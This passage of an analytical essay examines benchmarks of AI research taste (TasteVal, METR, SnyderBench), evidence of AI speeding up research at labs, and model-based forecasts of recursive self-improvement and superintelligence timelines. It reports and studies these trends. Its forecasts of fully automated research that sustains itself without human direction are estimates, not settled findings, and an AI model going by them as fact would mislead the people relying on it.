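TasteVal's results suggest a slightly steeper curve. Between GPT-5.2 and Opus 5.5, the compute multiplier rose from 0.28 to 2.30, or three doublings, and the final score rose from 0.70 to 1.14, or about 0.15 per doubling. The rate is nearly the same over the much longer stretch from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2.

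This relation can also account for the break. If the final score doubles every 14.6 months, it rises by $s \ln 2 / 14.6$ a month, so it climbs faster as it gets higher. Each rise of 0.15 doubles the compute multiplier, which gives

$$\text{doubling time of the multiplier} = \frac{0.15 \times 14.6}{s \ln 2} \approx \frac{3.2}{s} \text{ months}$$

The resulting doubling time is 14 months at GPT-4's score of 0.22, 6 months at 0.5, and 3 months at the experts' score of 1.0. The 14- and 3-month figures are close to the doubling times that Jaffe and Sherburn found before and after the break. A steady trend in the final score could therefore have produced a compute multiplier whose growth sped up throughout, without any special event in December 2025. Two straight lines fit such a curve better than one, so comparing the two fits can't distinguish a gradual acceleration from a sudden one.

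The relation is only rough, since o1 had the same final score as GPT-4 but more than twice its compute multiplier, but it still changes what a forecaster should expect. On a smooth curve, the 3.0-month figure would keep shrinking as long as the final score kept doubling, and would lengthen again if the score levelled off. Assuming a constant 3.0 months means assuming that the final score will now rise by the same amount each month.

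Newer models are also better at improving late in a run, when progress takes the most GPU time. The test score improved after the first 30 GPU hours in 43% of Fable 5.1's runs, compared with 21% of GPT-5's.

### What eight tasks can support

Searching a noisy series for its largest break will always turn one up, so Jaffe and Sherburn used a test that allows for an unknown break date. They also chose the break again in every resample when they calculated the interval on the doubling time. A single line explains 82% of the variation in the logarithm of the multiplier, and two lines explain 96%. The speed-up is therefore unlikely to be an artifact of the date they chose.

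The size of the speed-up is much less certain. The fast period covers only about nine months, or three doublings. At 3.0 months per doubling, a model released a year from now would have 16 times today's multiplier, but the interval allows anything from about 5 times to more than 130 times.

The recent trend probably looks a little steeper than it is, because Jaffe and Sherburn ran GPT-5.2 at "high" effort and the other reasoning models at their highest setting. GPT-5.2 is at the start of the fast period, so a low score for it makes the trend after it steeper. Opus 5.0's multiplier rose by a third between medium and maximum effort. If GPT-5.2 had gained as much from its top setting, the doubling time from GPT-5.2 to Opus 5.5 would be about 3.6 months instead of 3.1.

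The intervals also describe only tasks like the eight in the benchmark, which the same two people designed to run on a single GPU and return scores in minutes. Resampling these tasks shows how much the result depends on which of them are included, but it can't show how models would do on a month-long project with an unclear goal.

The steady trend in final scores is also uncertain. Jaffe and Sherburn did not detect a break in it ($p = 0.12$), but with eight tasks, they could easily have missed a moderate acceleration.

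### METR's tasks now take people more than a day

METR measures progress by a model's *time horizon*, which is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes in half of its attempts. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 20 November 2026) reported that time horizons on METR's mostly software tasks were doubling every 3.6 months. The best public models had reached time horizons of 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. On the coding and optimisation tasks, models usually matched or beat the skilled people who had tried the same tasks.

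The 3.6-month figure is close to TasteVal's 3.0 months, but the agreement is weaker support than it looks. Both teams tested many of the same models on work that a program can score, so a gain limited to such work would appear in both trends.

The same multiple of human time can also add different amounts of difficulty for a model. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty hardly changed between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks, then rose almost steadily. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The recent doublings in METR's trend are all above 30 minutes, so this problem affects the early part of the trend more than the latest part.

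Like TasteVal's trend, METR's is more reliable than any single score. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated METR's trend while allowing for uncertainty in how long people take on the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. The horizons could change by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, and counting failed human attempts raised them by 28% to 47%. Whether METR gave the harder tasks to stronger people remains untested. If it did, the human times on those tasks would be too short, and the doubling time could change.

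METR also added tasks that require judgement, including the evaluation-design task on which no model produced anything that METR's staff considered useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, according to Newsroom America. Kinniment and colleagues nevertheless found that models were improving on tasks that are hard to score. Both findings can be true, because a model's designs could go from hopeless to nearly adequate without any being useful. Rating each design on a scale, alongside designs by METR's own staff, would show whether the models were getting closer.

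### Judgement inside a laboratory

The benchmarks can't show whether weak judgement is already holding back research at AI companies. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the closest look outsiders have had. Over eleven weeks, METR's staff reviewed Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about fifteen of its employees. Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

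METR's main estimate is that Anthropic's models are improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025. The public evidence comes from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score of general capability. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that this index has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before (1.5 to 2.8 times at 95% confidence). Including other developers' models lowers the figure to 1.4. METR says this gap may exist because the index understated Anthropic's earlier models, or because Anthropic tunes its models less to benchmarks than its competitors do.

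METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent more acceleration over the next year. This finding would be important evidence about judgement if readers could see the reasoning, but *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) points out that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks.

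The doubling is compatible with a serious bottleneck later. Suppose choosing directions and interpreting results take a fifth of a project's time, and AI speeds up only the other work. Even if that work became instant, the project would be only five times faster. A laboratory that had doubled its pace would still be well below that limit and might see no sign of it.

The figures also don't reveal whether better taste contributed. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates how much AI must be helping researchers for progress to double. (Cotra works at METR but not on the assessment.) Training compute accounts for part of the progress and has not sped up in the same way, so algorithms must be improving two to three times as fast as before. In a simple model where labour and computing time for experiments matter equally,

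$$\text{rate of algorithmic progress} \propto \sqrt{\text{labour} \times \text{experiment compute}}$$

If experiment compute stayed the same, labour would have to be four to nine times as productive. Cotra raises this to about ten because ideas get harder to find as progress speeds up. Cotra also notes that Anthropic's staff informally report a factor of about twelve.

Better experimental taste would make each GPU hour more productive, so it multiplies experiment compute in the formula. For algorithms to improve 2.5 times as fast, the product under the square root has to rise by a factor of 6.25. An increase in labour could account for the whole rise. But if agents chose the experiments and had TasteVal's best multiplier of 2.3, labour would only need to rise by a factor of 2.7. Only a record of who chose each experiment could distinguish between these explanations.

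In *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (September 2026), OpenAI announced that it had built an automated "research intern" that can carry out well-defined tasks under human direction. The company said people still set the research priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue.

### Shallow and deep optimisation

Even if we accept TasteVal's measure, the trend may depend on a supply of fairly easy improvements. Jaffe and Sherburn think that models have climbed mainly through *shallow* and *moderate* optimisation, a distinction they take from the METR researcher Manish Shetty. In the data-selection task, changing how often the Zulu documents repeat would be shallow, and adapting a quality filter for English web pages to work on Basque would be moderate. *Deep* optimisation would need a new idea, such as an unknown principle for deciding which documents improve a model the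 most, or a method from a distant field that nobody had thought to apply.

Jaffe and Sherburn report that Tom Cunningham and Shetty have found the same pattern outside TasteVal, in many benchmarks of AI research. Shetty has also studied it in NanoGPT, a small language model that programmers compete to train as quickly as possible. According to METR's measurements, agents are approaching the cost-effectiveness of expert researchers on this kind of optimisation task.

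Cunningham and Shetty compare AI research to picking apples, which helps explain why TasteVal's rate might not transfer to a leading laboratory. Models and experts start each TasteVal task from a naive baseline with many easy improvements left to find, like low fruit on an unpicked tree. Hundreds of skilled people have already worked for years on a leading laboratory's training recipe, so fewer easy improvements probably remain. An agent that can find the easy improvements in half the time has a large advantage on a TasteVal task but perhaps very little on the laboratory's recipe.

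However, models have already beaten the expert baseline by combining known methods, although none of their submissions contained an invention. Most published machine learning also combines and adapts earlier work, so moderate optimisation may achieve a lot. Useful combinations may even become easier to find as models read more of the literature and connect parts of it that few people know together.

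A benchmark builder could test whether the models' compute multipliers depend on easy gains by giving the model and a new group of experts the best submission so far, instead of a naive one, to improve on. Repeating this several times would use up the easy gains. If the multipliers stayed as high in the fifth round as in the first, this concern would be much weaker.

### Putting the rate into a forecast

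Forecasters used to set their figures for research taste by expert judgement. Jaffe and Sherburn replaced one such figure in the AI Futures Model with their own measurement. Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and colleagues published the model in December 2025. It simulates the path from fully automated coding to artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI far more capable than the best people.

In that model, the later part of the path depends heavily on how fast taste improves. It can end in a *taste-only singularity*, an idea that *On the Possibility of a Tastularity* explains informally. An automated researcher with better taste needs fewer experiments, so it can improve its own taste sooner. Meanwhile, further improvements get harder to find. The outcome depends on which effect is stronger. If the first doubling of taste takes six months and each later one takes 80% as long as the one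 before, the total time for any number of doublings stays below

$$\frac{6}{1 - 0.8} = 30 \text{ months}$$

In reality, something would stop the process before taste became infinite. If each doubling took 10% longer than the last, taste would keep improving, but without such a burst.

The model measures improvement in taste per unit of general capability instead of per month. TasteVal's compute multiplier has doubled every 4.6 ECI points since GPT-5.2, compared with about every 8 points in Kokotajlo's settings. Over 24 points of progress, taste would grow 8-fold at the slower rate and 37-fold at the faster one. The table shows how this difference affects the results of 10,000 simulations.

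| Result | Kokotajlo's settings | With TasteVal's rate |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a taste-only singularity | 51% | 88% |
| Chance of ASI before 2030 | 46% | 69% |
| Median date of ASI | 2030.5 (mid-2030) | 2028.9 (late 2028) |

Jaffe and Sherburn call these naive extrapolations and not forecasts. They depend on four assumptions:

1. The rate since GPT-5.2 continues for as long as the simulations run.
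2. The parts of taste that TasteVal doesn't measure, above all problem selection, improve at the same rate per ECI point.
3. The rate on single-GPU tasks with quick scores also holds in frontier research, which uses far more compute and runs many experiments in parallel.
4. Kokotajlo's settings of 16 August 2026 are right about everything else.

Even if all four hold, the measurement is not precise enough to establish the change. The 95% confidence interval on the 4.6 points runs from 3.1 to 8.8, so it includes the 8 that Kokotajlo used. The jump from 51% to 88% shows how sensitive the model is to this number, not that the old number was wrong.

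The second assumption matters most for anyone interested in research taste as a whole. Suppose that overall taste is the geometric mean of experimental taste and problem selection. If problem selection didn't improve, overall taste would take 9.2 ECI points to double. That is slower than Kokotajlo's settings, so TasteVal's result would push the forecast later. However, problem selection would have to improve only about a seventh as fast as experimental taste to bring the combined rate back to one doubling per 8 points. A forecaster who expects some improvement but doesn't know how much can't say with confidence which way TasteVal should move the date.

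TasteVal's own data on prediction also don't fit well with a burst of progress in 2028. *On the Possibility of a Tastularity* argues that a researcher with enough taste could infer everything from experiments that others have already done. This extreme version of the argument requires near-perfect prediction, though taste can improve without it. Jaffe and Sherburn's trend in predicting scores would not close 90% of the gap between a simple guess and the noise floor until October 2030, with an interval from October 2029 to December 2031.

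In a second, more guarded forecast, *The economics of recursive self-improvement* (September 2026), Cunningham and colleagues ask when AI could keep speeding up algorithmic progress without more physical compute. In their model, this requires each additional ECI point to raise research effort by about 17%. They estimate that each point raises it by only about 9%, but they leave out taste. Jaffe and Sherburn add taste as a second channel, through which the value of experiment compute doubles every 4.6 ECI points. This is an increase of 16% per point, with a confidence interval of 8% to 25%.

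Progress then sustains itself over most of the range that Cunningham and colleagues consider plausible for the returns to better researchers, if AI directs every experiment and no research money goes to people. If a third of the spending still goes to human researchers, progress sustains itself only in the upper half of that range, and not at all once experiments take more than about 30% of the budget. Full automation is a demanding condition, because people still choose the priorities at OpenAI, and meeting it would require the kind of judgement that TasteVal leaves out.

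### A lag or a growing chasm?

How much weight these forecasts deserve depends on whether progress on verifiable tasks carries over to the rest of research. Models may be getting better at science in general, with gains appearing first on work that is easy to test and some months later on open-ended work. Or the gap between the two may keep widening. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see a "growing chasm" between performance on verifiable and open-ended tasks. They also expect human and organisational change to limit the pace of AI's effects more than capability does.

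The best evidence for a short delay is TasteVal's test with the score hidden, although the test still gave the models the problem to work on. Hiding the score roughly halved Opus 5.0's compute multiplier, a loss equal to about three months of progress at the current rate (with an interval from zero to about seven months). The older Opus 4.5 lost a similar proportion, so there is no sign that the gap grew between the two models. METR's finding that models are improving on hard-to-score tasks and the improved study designs in SnyderBench also suggest a short delay.

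The evidence for the chasm is stronger on tasks where a model has to decide what is worth doing. The newest models tested on SnyderBench mostly failed to pick better research questions, even though their research designs improved. On Anthropic's TASTE benchmark, Fable 5 matched researchers' preferences on 60% of pairs, while other researchers matched them on 77%. Results from METR's evaluation-design task also support the chasm.

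A gap could also plausibly grow because reinforcement learning needs many quick, reliable rewards, which are available in mathematics and programming but not in choosing a research direction. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* reports faster progress on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics. It found no acceleration on WeirdML V2, a test that gives models no external tools and is less similar to recent training. However, Epoch AI had only about a year of earlier data for that test, so it could have missed a change.

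Data from inside companies complicate both readings. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), published in November, gives figures on how well agents do the company's own work. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without human help. That suggests a time horizon of around three hours on real work, roughly a ninth of the 27 hours METR measured on tasks with checkable answers. The agents and the definitions of success differ, so the ratio is only a rough guide.

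But the agents were not always better at verifiable work than at open-ended work. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs, which involve some judgement about whether a run looks healthy, but failed 75% of complex coding tasks on the software that runs trained models, even though a program can test that software. Evidently other things also make real projects difficult, such as the size of the existing code or instructions that people never wrote down.

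In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam (2026) draws a stronger conclusion from the same release and from Google's figures. Naam compares the length of tasks that agents complete 80% of the time inside OpenAI and Google with estimates for the same models based on METR's trend. The estimates are 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's, and Naam finds that the gap with the forecasts widened between June and October.

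An 80% threshold exaggerates such gaps when some of the tasks are impossible, an objection that Naam also discusses. If no one can complete 15% of the requests at a company, because a file is missing or the request makes no sense, an agent has to succeed at 94% of the others to reach 80%. Benchmark builders remove impossible tasks, so part of the 33-fold difference may come from the requests rather than the agents. Having employees attempt a sample of the same requests would show how large that part is.

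The evidence that a gap exists is thus much stronger than the evidence that it is growing. For experiments on a problem with a fixed goal, a delay of a few months fits the data at least as well as a chasm. For problem selection, SnyderBench's results across a long series of models favour the chasm, but its human graders did not agree on which questions were better. Forecasters who assume that the two parts of taste improve together rely on the less well-supported reading.

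Repeating the same open-ended tests on each new model would help more than adding new tests. It would show whether the delay between a model's result on the visible metric and an equal result on the hidden one stays at about three months through 2027 (a fixed lag) or lengthens (a growing chasm). METR could track problem selection similarly by asking every new model to design evaluations, mixing those designs with its staff's own, and recording when the staff first choose and use a model's design.
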